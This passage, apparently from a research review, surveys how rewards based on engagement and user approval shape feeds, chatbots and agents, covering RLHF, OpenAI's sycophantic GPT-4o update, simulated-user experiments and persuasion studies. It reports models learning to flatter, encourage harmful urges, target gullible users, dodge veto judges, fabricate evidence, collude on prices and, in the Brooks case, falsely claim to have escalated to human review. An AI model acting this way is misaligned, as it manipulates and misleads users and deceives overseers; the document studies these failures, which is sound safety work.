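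Another approach, often called bridging, is to rank posts by approval across political divides. Suppose 80% of people on one side and 10% on the other approve of one post, while 40% of each side approve of a second. Ranking by average approval puts the divisive post first, at 45% to 40%, but ranking by each post's lower figure puts the second post first, at 40% to 10%. X uses a related method to decide which Community Notes, short corrections written by users, appear under posts. But bridging also ranks accurate posts low when one side dislikes them.

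Platforms can also leave the ranking in place and remove the rewards that do the most damage. Facebook first gave its "angry" reaction the same 5 points as other emojis, later cut it to 1.5, and in 2020 cut it to zero. The last cut had no effect on engagement, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a short summary of a news report on the company's documents. Milli and colleagues also cite an early result from Piccardi's team that moving hostile posts down the feed didn't reduce how often people liked and shared posts.

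These examples suggest that companies can remove some hostility with little loss of engagement. Larger changes may reduce engagement more, and companies have been reluctant to accept that. In 2020, Facebook stopped favoring posts that were likely to spread through long chains of reshares, but only for civic and health topics, where early tests of the change had shown less false content. When the team proposed extending the change to other topics, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but not to launching it if it substantially reduced the company's measure of meaningful interactions, a proxy that had become a goal in itself.

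X may be trying something narrower. Mick reports that in late 2026 the company added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X, predicted replies no longer count for labeled posts, though Mick couldn't confirm that this step was running. The labels might miss the accusation against the mayor, which could get many replies without pushing people to respond.

### From people's posts to agents' actions

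The scoring formula could serve as an agent's reward almost unchanged. A developer who trained an agent to write posts that get replies from the same audience would probably reward hostility, because people reply to what they object to. The choice of weights would matter for the same reason as in a feed, and asking people what they want to see would again give different answers from counting their reactions.

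An agent trained for engagement could also go further than a feed, because a ranking program can only choose among posts that somebody has written, whereas training changes what the agent itself produces. The Spanish parties felt some reluctance about attacking their opponents, but an agent has only whatever restraint its original training gave it.

On the other hand, an AI agent might behave much better to begin with. Political parties were already producing many negative posts when Facebook changed its ranking points, whereas a language model that almost never insults anyone produces few insults for the reward to reinforce. Training language models to write engaging posts tests this directly, as does watching agents compete for upvotes on Moltbook.

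The studies of feeds are weaker evidence about actions than about words. They measured what people posted, saw and believed, and none counted riots or broken agreements. An agent that controls a budget or a power grid could do things that no post can, and its audience might react differently to a blackout than to an insult. The popularity of entertainment on X also suggests that an agent could hold an audience's attention without harming anyone.

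The penalties in X's formula would not transfer well to AI agents, because they depend on negative feedback from viewers. Someone who sees an offensive post can report it, mute its author or choose "not interested". If an agent entertains its audience by spending a village's emergency fund on fireworks, losing the fund hurts the villagers, but the viewers have no reason to use any of those options.

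## Chat models trained on users' approval

Chatbot developers already use people's reactions as rewards, including a paid rater's choice between two answers, a user's thumbs-up, or a user's decision to keep talking.

### From ratings to a reward

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, give the standard formulas behind RLHF. They assume that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), where r is the reward model's score for an answer. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A leads by 1 point, it is 73%. The chatbot's objective is its average score minus a penalty of β times its drift from the starting model.

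A common shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot on the pairs themselves, with the same objective.

A slight preference among raters can have a large effect. If they prefer agreeable answers to candid ones 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the scores differ by the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. Training that fully optimizes the objective multiplies the chatbot's starting odds of an agreeable answer by 1.5 to the power of 1/β. If 5% of its answers were agreeable at first, the share rises to about 7% under a strong drift penalty (β = 1) and about 75% under a weak one (β = 0.1).

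The raters' choices also show which answer they preferred but not why. Hahm and colleagues demonstrated this problem by building a model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI" and whose worse answers didn't. GPT-4.1, standing in for the raters, ranked the answers by how helpful and harmless they were. Between answers with nearly the same content, it ranked the one without "AI" higher 79% of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings scored the one with "AI" higher 77% of the time, and reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%. The word didn't spread when answers with and without it were equally good.

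Hahm and colleagues created this correlation on purpose. A similar one could arise by accident if a chatbot's most helpful answers were also its most dramatic. Raters who cared only about helpfulness would then also train the chatbot to be dramatic.

### Agreement, confidence and vividness

Of the behaviors that training on users' approval might encourage, agreeing with the user has the best evidence. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that users' ratings can favor more agreeable answers. Researchers call this behavior sycophancy, which covers both flattery and telling people what they want to hear.

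In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) analyzed which features of an answer affected its rating from users simulated by a language model. In conversations about politics, agreeing with the user's ideology raised the rating most. In conversations about personal problems, asking the user a question raised the rating and suggesting professional help lowered it. Plain refusals and phrases urging caution lowered ratings in both kinds of conversation. Because the users were simulated, these results may not match what real people like.

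Disliking caution isn't quite the same as preferring confidence, and in the political conversations, words such as "however" raised the rating. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a more relevant study with real people, in which Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can teach models to convince raters that wrong answers to factual and coding questions are right.

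None of these studies scored how vivid the answers were, so they don't show that raters prefer thrilling answers to dull ones. But rewarding agreement can produce drama indirectly when the user is already upset. For example, if a furious user wants to confront a neighbor at midnight, an agreeable chatbot will support the confrontation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The company trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards, including rewards for correct, helpful and safe answers. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also included changes involving memory and fresher data.

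The updated model flattered people, and OpenAI also lists "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions" among the model's faults. The company's early assessment was that each change in the update had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

For example, suppose a candid answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.5 on the thumbs reward, while a flattering answer scores 0.8 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.4, the candid answer has the higher total, 1.20 to 1.16. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer has the higher total, 1.34 to 1.30, even though it scores lower on the main reward.

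Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to get thumbs-up clicks. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

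By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a release because of a model's behavior, even when user trials look good.

This evidence is valuable because it comes from a real product with about 500 million weekly users. But OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a test of the thumbs reward alone. In its accounts, OpenAI also doesn't say how often the model encouraged anger or impulsive acts, or whether anyone acted on the model's advice.

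### Experiments with simulated users

Williams and colleagues studied this kind of reward about five months earlier, in a more controlled setting. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model, talk to simulated users, each played by a language model that rated the conversation. They then trained Llama to make the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely, and repeated the process. The table shows the four kinds of conversation.

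| Conversation | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful urge, such as violence or drug use | Encourage the urge |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks about a disputed issue | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

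Except in some of the advice conversations, the model behaved almost entirely well before training, yet harmful replies appeared within a few rounds. Rewards can reinforce only behaviors that already occur, but these results suggest that those behaviors can be very rare at first. In the advice conversations, the simulated users also became much more likely to take the harmful action they were considering.

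At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behavior. Williams and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value hard truths. They repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, in which as few as 2% gave high ratings for harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and the others appropriate advice. It could identify the susceptible users from background information that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the background didn't mention gullibility.

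The next table illustrates why training can favor this behavior, using invented chances of a thumbs-up.

| Model's behavior | Susceptible users (2%) | Other users (98%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 30% | 70% | 69.2% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Harmful encouragement for susceptible users only | 90% | 70% | 70.4% |

Targeting susceptible users gets the highest approval, but only 1.2 percentage points more than giving everyone sound advice. A company that tracked only average approval would hardly notice the difference.

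Standard tests also missed the harmful behavior. Williams and colleagues found that training often left the model's sycophancy and toxicity scores unchanged, even when every user had rewarded harm. When only 2% of users had, the scores were the same as before training. When the researchers let the trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost never decided against the harmful behavior and usually justified it as good for the user.

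The mixed-user experiment is good evidence that the ratings caused the harm, because the same training produced opposite behavior toward users who gave different ratings. Its main weakness is that the researchers decided what the susceptible users would reward, so it shows what happens if such users exist but not how common they are.

### Vetoes and mixed-in safety data

One remedy is to stop the model from learning from harmful conversations, even when users liked them. Williams and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto the harmful ones. They tried four versions of the veto, which used a general question about harm, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict cutoff, or the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was consistently the best.

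In the booking conversations, the veto stopped the model from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This let it avoid mentioning the error, and the judge was less likely to object. A rule that every reply must mention a failed booking would close this loophole, but a developer would have to discover it first.

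In the therapy and political conversations, the judge vetoed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behavior from borderline conversations that the judge had accepted.

The other remedy was to mix in ordinary safety data, pairs of answers in which people had marked the safer or more helpful one. This didn't reduce the harm by much, even when such data made up 75% of the training material. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer while still encouraging harmful urges in therapy conversations. This may be because the added examples were more like the tests than like the conversations in which the model was rewarded for harm.

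### Why the setting matters

Eshuijs and colleagues adapted three of these settings (therapy, advice and politics) to find out which models are most at risk. They trained 11 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Half the simulated users rewarded harmful or biased replies. A separate model scored the harm in each reply from 1 to 10, and the researchers compared the scores for these users with the scores for the rest. Three people checked 150 of the replies and agreed with the scoring model about as well as they agreed with one another.

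The amount of targeted harm that models learned fell with model size in therapy (rank correlation −0.84) but rose with size in advice (0.81) and politics (0.72).

To explain the reversal, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually made the advice setting more like the therapy one. When they told the model it was a therapist, larger models were no longer more harmful than smaller ones. The results came close to those for therapy only after the researchers also described susceptible users as vulnerable in the model's instructions and gave both groups messages in the same style, so that a user's wish for approval no longer showed in the writing. The likely explanation is that larger models respond better to open warnings about a vulnerable user, but are also better at noticing and exploiting a subtle wish for approval.

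The paper's title attributes these effects to safety training, but the researchers tested safety training directly only in the therapy setting. There, they trained two models of about 7 billion parameters on user ratings, starting from versions with no training in following instructions or avoiding harm. These models became far more harmful than finished models of the same size, so earlier safety training did protect against harm in therapy. Nobody has made the same comparison for advice or politics, so the reversal in those settings has been linked only to model size.

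The protection was also hard to detect in advance. Three models in one family, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed no targeted harm at the start of training. Halfway through, harm from the 4-billion-parameter model rose sharply, and it eventually exceeded that of the family's two smallest models.

The training method may explain why safety training held up better here than in the earlier experiments. Williams and colleagues trained on the 10 best and 10 worst of every 160 conversations, so a rare harmful reply could strongly influence the model if a user rated it very highly. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, which mostly reinforces what a model already does often. Models could also earn high ratings in harmless ways, such as asking the user questions, and larger models in the therapy setting earned many of their high ratings without encouraging harm.

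### Rewarding longer conversations

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. It scored the chatbot's replies using users' behavior rather than what they said they liked. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a small reward model trained on millions of the app's conversations. The most successful version predicted whether the user would keep talking without asking for a different reply. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the app showed the one with the highest score.

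This method selects among the chatbot's replies without training the chatbot, which limits how often the app can show dramatic ones. If 5% of the chatbot's replies are dramatic, at least one of four candidates will be dramatic about 19% of the time, so the app can't show dramatic replies more often than that. With 16 candidates, the limit rises to 56%. The company planned to fine-tune the chatbot on new conversations, which could have removed the limit.

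Irvine and colleagues tested three versions of the reward over 30 days, each on a separate group of new users. The figures are changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users who returned on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

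A 30% gain means that if 10 out of 100 users would otherwise have returned after a month, 13 did. The paper also reports gains of up to 70% in conversation length, but those come from different tests. In the table, the reward for longer conversations was the worst of the three at bringing people back, so even two measures of engagement can favor different replies.

Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether users were happier, lonelier or more dependent on the chatbot, or how often the selected replies were harmful. They also didn't analyze what made a reply successful. A good joke, a cliffhanger and an appeal not to leave could all have kept people talking. Engagement also depends on more than content, since making the chatbot one second slower shortened conversations by 3%. The study is strong evidence that companies can select for engagement in a real product, but it doesn't show whether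 doing so makes chatbots more dangerous.

### The Allan Brooks transcripts

Allan Brooks was a 47-year-old father in Toronto with no psychiatric history, according to Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues. He began by discussing thought experiments with ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that would change the world. He repeatedly asked whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times.

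Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyzed over a million words of transcripts. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT told Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet. It treated supposed signals from his future self as evidence that he couldn't die. It encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to warn the US National Security Agency.

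This went on for nearly a month. When Brooks realized what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI, it claimed to have sent the case for urgent human review, which it could not do. Adler recommends giving chatbots an accurate list of their own features and regularly testing whether they describe themselves honestly.

The conversation fits the theory that training on approval produces chatbots that escalate whatever a user brings to them. But we can't tell from it whether the reward caused the escalation, because nobody knows what a differently trained model would have told Brooks. Adler dates the episode to May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn its sycophantic update, so the reward that update added for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably wasn't responsible. OpenAI also uses such ratings more generally, according to its first account of the update, *Sycophancy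 in GPT‑4o*, so approval may still have contributed.

Brooks also influenced the conversation. His requests for reassurance invited agreement, which gave him a reason to go further. Dohnány et al. describe this kind of feedback loop between a chatbot's tendencies and a person's biases, and reproduce it in simulations. A model that learned from ordinary text how stories continue might also keep raising the stakes, even without being rewarded for approval. The case became famous because it was so extreme, so it is a poor guide to what usually happens.

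Researchers at Stanford University studied 19 transcripts of such conversations, and Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, reports that some people went on to take dangerous actions in the real world. The study does not isolate the effect of the reward. To do that, researchers could take two copies of one model, train only one of them on users' ratings, and give both the Brooks transcript up to, say, a hundred different points. If the copy trained on ratings endorsed Brooks's beliefs in its next reply more often than the other copy did, the reward would be the likely reason.

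### Ratings given later

OpenAI first attributed the GPT-4o problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, and planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. This should help when users discover the harm later. For example, someone whose chatbot falsely reports a successful booking may click thumbs-up that evening and thumbs-down at the airport. If the developer waits for the second rating, training will not reward the lie.

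Waiting helps less when users never connect the harm to the chatbot, or when the chatbot has changed their minds. Two weeks into his ordeal, Brooks might well have rated ChatGPT highly. He would also have counted as a loyal user in Chai's figures for most of the month, so returning to the app is a particularly poor measure of long-term benefit. Researchers might get a better measure by asking former users, or by asking people to reread an old conversation after some time away from the chatbot.

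Training a model to maximize satisfaction over a long conversation adds a risk, because the model has more time to influence the person who will rate it. Williams and colleagues rewarded conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with conversations of one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as training methods improve.

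### Testing chatbots on grievances

Most safety tests for violent extremism check whether a chatbot would help someone plan an attack or write propaganda. The Elevate benchmark covers an earlier stage, when a person is angry but may not have a plan. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which works with governments and technology companies against terrorist content online, developed it with Digital Public Square. Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, interviewed Mackenzie Rice of the foundation about its tests of 11 chatbots.

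In these scenarios, a simulated user who is vulnerable to radicalization talks with the chatbot over several turns. Windeler and Rice explain in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that the designers base the scenarios on research into real extremism, and that specialists check whether they are realistic. Some of those specialists work directly with people leaving extremist movements.

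In some scenarios the user wants information, and the chatbot has to recognize when to withhold all or part of an answer. In others the user expresses a grievance, and the chatbot has to avoid making it more extreme. The most basic of the benchmark's three criteria forbids ideological escalation, whether the chatbot endorses the user's ideas or introduces new ones. A chatbot fails a scenario if most judges give it a failing grade. Rice told Jankowicz that the designers didn't require unanimity because people disagree about when venting becomes dangerous.

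Sycophancy was one of the designers' initial concerns, and the grievance scenarios test for it well because agreeing with an angry person is an easy way to please them. But Elevate measures what finished chatbots write, not how developers trained them or whether real users become violent. A chatbot could fail because of a reward for approval, weak safety training or something else. A developer could narrow this down by running the benchmark on a model just before and just after adding users' ratings to its training. The simulated users would need to include people whose need for approval shows only in how they write, because Williams and colleagues found harm aimed at only 2% of users.

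## Language models trained to win a simulated audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) is the most direct test of whether a language model trained to please an audience learns harmful behavior. El and Zou trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that simulated people would prefer. They then checked the text for falsehoods, inflammatory political language and encouragement of dangerous acts.

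### How the contest worked

The two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, have about 8 billion parameters each. Every message started from a real source: an Amazon listing for an electronic product, a congressional candidate's biography, or a news article. Each task had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

The training examples came from a contest:

1. The model reads a source and writes two messages, with some reasoning before each.
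2. Twenty simulated people read both messages but not the source. GPT-4o-mini plays all of them, using a short biography for each.
3. Each person writes down some thoughts, then chooses which product to buy, which candidate to vote for or which post to like.
4. The program keeps the message that most of them chose, along with the reasoning behind it, and discards the other.

In rejection fine-tuning (RFT), the model trains on the winning messages. Text feedback (TFB) also trains it to predict what all twenty people wrote about the two messages. These comments might include details that a vote for one pitch leaves out, such as that a shopper liked the battery life but distrusted the slogan. Training made a single pass through the examples and changed only a small set of added parameters.

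The models were also instructed to be truthful. When writing posts, for example, they were to aim for the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts". The models had the same instructions before training, so the instruction to seek likes can't by itself explain a difference between a model before and after training.

### What the training changed

Each trained model competed against its untrained version for the simulated audience's votes. The gains in the table are percentage points above 50%, which would be a tie. The other rows give the share of messages in which GPT-4o detected a problem.

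| | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, RFT | Qwen, TFB | Llama, untrained | Llama, RFT | Llama, TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales:** gain | | 0.1 | 0.5 | | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| **Elections:** gain | | 2.4 | 3.0 | | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Populist language | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
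| **Social media:** gain | | 5.4 | 7.5 | | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Disinformation | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Encouraging harm | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts. With text feedback, the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 posts in 1,024. In one case, the source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Pakistan, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80.

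In Llama's posts, by contrast, disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% after training with text feedback, yet the audience still preferred the trained model. Even after the same kind of training, Qwen's posts contained less disinformation than the untrained Llama's, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the training.

Qwen's sales pitches don't fit the idea that models trade honesty for wins either. Misrepresentation rose by 57% with rejection fine-tuning, but the win rate barely changed. That rise is only about five more pitches in 1,024. If the increase is real, it looks more like a side effect of fine-tuning than something the audience selected for.

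Disinformation can't explain most of Qwen's success on social media. After training, it appeared in an extra 3.1% of posts. If all of those posts won and would otherwise have tied, they would add about 1.6 points to the win rate, but the win rate rose by 7.5 points. Unless the detector missed a lot of disinformation, the audience must have liked something else about the trained model's writing.

### The numbers in the abstract

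The paper's abstract pairs each gain with a harm, and two of the three pairs combine results from different models or training methods.

| Gain and harm in the abstract | Source of the gain | Source of the harm | Harm in the model with that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3% more sales, 14.0% more deceptive marketing | Llama, RFT | Llama, TFB | 5.7% |
| 4.9% more votes, 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populism | Llama, TFB | Qwen, RFT | 26.2% and 8.5% |
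| 7.5% more engagement, 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more encouragement of harm | Qwen, TFB | Qwen, TFB | The same |

Correcting the pairs makes the sales result much weaker and the election disinformation result slightly stronger. El and Zou's abstract on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, still contains the mixed pairs. Also, nobody bought anything, so "more sales" means winning 56.3% of contests instead of 50%.

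A Language Log commenter fairly objected to the "spurious precision" of these figures. El and Zou ran the detector three times on each model's messages. It found disinformation in 3.2%, 3.7% and 5.0% of the posts Qwen wrote after rejection fine-tuning. The repeated runs measure how much the detector varies, but not how much the results would change if the models were trained again.

### A different audience

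El and Zou repeated the whole experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The table shows the relative change in each problem, averaged over both models and both training methods.

| Problem | Audience with biographies | Audience with demographics only |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Populism in elections | +9.8% | +19.3% |
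| Disinformation in elections | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | +71.1% | +9.2% |
| Encouraging harm on social media | +22.1% | −5.7% |

The trained models won by larger margins, on average, with the second audience than with the first, except on social media with rejection fine-tuning. But problems increased in only 13 of the 20 comparisons, compared with 18 for the first audience. A model can therefore become more popular without becoming more harmful, and a small change in how researchers describe the audience can determine whether harm increases too. El and Zou suggest that populist language appeals to people of every age and income, while disinformation may work on people with particular worldviews, which show up in a biography but not in a list of demographics.

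Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harm are the closest these experiments come to destabilizing behavior, and the evidence is more consistent for populism, which rose in all eight comparisons. In one example, the description of a candidate changed from a "defender of our Constitution" to an opponent of the "radical progressive left's assault" on it. Encouragement of harm rose by only three or four posts in 1,024 with the first audience and text feedback, and it fell in three of four comparisons with the second audience. In all of these experiments, the models could only write text.

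### What the judges and the detector could notice

The audience with biographies included fictional characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. A more serious weakness is that these judges never saw the sources, so they could not catch an invented fact. A real shopper might know the product, read reviews or return it. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could reduce the problem by punishing fabrication.

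In a test of one of the sales models on real people, 38 participants compared pitches for 49 products and chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). That is close to the 55.9% in simulation, so the gain in appeal carried over to people. The test doesn't show that people reward dishonesty, because at the rate the detector found, only one or two of the 49 pitches would have misrepresented anything.

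The detector also used narrower tests than the names of the problems suggest. For disinformation, it checked whether a message contained numbers that weren't in the prompt, so it would miss a false accusation without a number and flag a true statistic from elsewhere. For populism, it looked for charged phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people", which many peaceful campaigns use.

To check the detector, El and Zou labeled 100 messages by hand, 20 for each question. The detector's labels mostly matched theirs, but it found only six of the ten posts that encouraged harm. It wrongly flagged none of the ten harmless posts, but ten posts are too few to rule out a low rate of false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts would pass this test about 90% of the time, and it would raise about ten false alarms on 1,024 posts. The real detector flagged only about 16 of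 the untrained Qwen's posts for encouraging harm. False alarms would affect both the trained and untrained versions of a model, but a livelier style might cause more of them.

The biggest gap in the design is the lack of a neutral comparison. El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, so fine-tuning in general could have caused the changes. They could have trained another copy on messages picked by coin toss, and one more on messages the audience considered most accurate. If disinformation had risen in those copies too, the audience's preferences would not be the cause.

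*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) came closer to this by rewarding models either for business results or for honesty. After 50 steps of online reinforcement learning, deception had moved by only 2 points in each direction, too little to rule out chance. But fine-tuning on examples selected for honesty made the model lie less often. So the behavior selected for can affect how often a model lies, though a short or weak training run may not show it.

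### Persuading a juror

Nobody appears to have repeated El and Zou's experiment exactly. The closest follow-up is *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which also uses Qwen3-8B, along with a smaller model from the same family. The model plays a prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. It receives a fixed list of evidence and has three turns to persuade a juror, played by another language model, to convict. After each turn the juror reports a probability of conviction, and the prosecutor's reward is almost entirely the rise in that probability. Because the evidence is fixed, invented claims are easier to count than in an open debate.

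Before training, Qwen3-8B moved a stubborn juror, who started at 10%, up by an average of 37 percentage points. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, it moved the juror up by 86 points, and its invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also invented more claims when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on.

The smaller model gave false information more often when it trained against a harder audience. With a neutral juror, 73% of its trials contained false information, compared with nearly all of them with the stubborn juror.

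Wei and colleagues also estimated something close to the covariance in the Price equation. They labeled which of 42 persuasion strategies appeared in each of 8,800 trials and compared the labels with the juror's final belief, adjusting for the strength of the case, the model and the prompt. The strategies most strongly associated with success included misrepresenting evidence, inventing facts and pressuring the juror to change their mind, as well as some honest ones, such as logical argument. The model could therefore earn reward honestly, but the reward did not favor honest strategies over dishonest ones.

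Some of the models' invented claims may have been errors rather than lies. When Wei and colleagues asked successive versions of the models whether the same invented claims were true, versions from later in training made more mistakes. Training had apparently made the models worse at telling evidence from fiction.

They tried several remedies:

- **Instructions:** Describing the forbidden strategies reduced their use by 14% in the untrained Qwen3-8B, but the effect faded during training. The model's reasoning sometimes noted that a strategy was forbidden just before the model used it.
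- **Fabrication training:** The models learned to recognize invented claims almost perfectly, and went on using about as many forbidden strategies as before.
- **Penalties:** Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden strategy reduced their use by 55% in Qwen3-8B. But the model's power to move the juror improved by only 26%, while training without a penalty had more than doubled it.
- **Penalties after honest examples:** When Qwen3-8B first trained on honest arguments written by GPT-5.4-mini, the penalty reduced forbidden strategies by 60% and persuasiveness still improved by 49%.

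These results strengthen the case that the reward matters, because changing the reward changed the behavior and informing the model did not. The main weakness is that a single model served as the juror, looked for forbidden strategies and set the penalties, so the prosecutor may have learned partly to phrase those strategies in ways that model failed to detect.

A company that sells access to its models can also refuse some kinds of training. OpenAI rejected El and Zou's election data when they tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through its service, but allowed them to train on sales and social media data.

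### Real people and real votes

The best evidence from real audiences concerns political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models meant to change their minds. One of the three experiments compared two ways of using earlier conversations to make open models more persuasive.

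In the first, the models trained on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This resembles rejection fine-tuning, but it raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points and had no clear effect on persuasion. In the second, a reward model predicted how much each candidate reply would change the person's mind, and the program sent the one with the highest prediction out of at least 12. Persuasion rose by 2.3 points and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2. As in Chai's app, this selected replies without training the model that wrote them.

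False claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims, and models that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims and was no more persuasive. Across all the conversations, inaccurate claims had no detectable link with persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. Rewarding accurate information might therefore preserve much of the persuasive effect. In the Old Bailey trials, by contrast, fabrication itself was associated with success, perhaps because simulated jurors are easier to fool than real people.

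In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a reward model on about 400,000 comments from Reddit, a discussion site where users vote comments up or down. The reward model learned from the votes to predict which comments would do well compared with the comment they answered. The researchers then used it to train six language models, once on ordinary chat prompts and once on Reddit conversations.

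Training on ordinary prompts made all six models less truthful on a test of common misconceptions, but toxicity fell in five and barely changed in the sixth. Training on Reddit conversations raised toxicity in three models and lowered it in the other three. Scott and Roberts write that the reward reduced factuality in every condition, but in their results three models became more truthful when trained on Reddit conversations. The loss of truthfulness was still the more consistent effect, and a reward based on real votes doesn't reliably make a model hostile.

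### Deception without an audience reward

Competing agents also deceive one another without being trained to please an audience. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 simulations. In each, usually four language models each ran a vending machine business for a year. The agents were instructed to run a profitable business, and were neither encouraged to deceive nor forbidden from it.

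Of the 2,583 emails that agents sent one another, 12.6% contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt at collusion. In one such email, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed that it and a rival both charge $2.50 for standard items. The odds of such an email were 1.65 times as high after the sender had received one, and 1.58 times as high when the sender was short of stock. More capable models didn't behave consistently better or worse.

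This rate isn't comparable with those in El and Zou's experiment, because the tasks and definitions differ. But it shows that scarcity and rivals' conduct can produce deception without an audience reward. Bidding for contracts can also produce it. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), bidding agents deceived at rates above 84% when the instructions didn't mention deception. GPT-5 deceived more when given explicit permission, but it didn't win more contracts.

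Selection can change agents' behavior even when they don't know what it favors. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes agents that drifted toward shorter and less accurate work, although nobody had told them how payment worked or given them feedback.

Researchers could also use the vending simulation to test whether audience training changes what models do as well as what they write. Its agents can set prices, buy stock and send one another money or goods, and the simulator records all of it. An email proposing to fix prices is already an attempt at collusion, and researchers can check the records to see whether prices then moved. They could put audience-trained and neutrally trained copies of one model into this market and count misleading emails, broken promises and cases of price-fixing.

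## Moltbook, a social network where AI agents earn upvotes

Moltbook is a discussion site modeled on Reddit, except that only AI agents are supposed to post and people can only watch. It opened in late January 2026, and Meta bought it on March 10. Agents write posts in communities called submolts, comment on one another's posts, and vote posts and comments up or down. An agent's karma is a running total of the approval it has earned.

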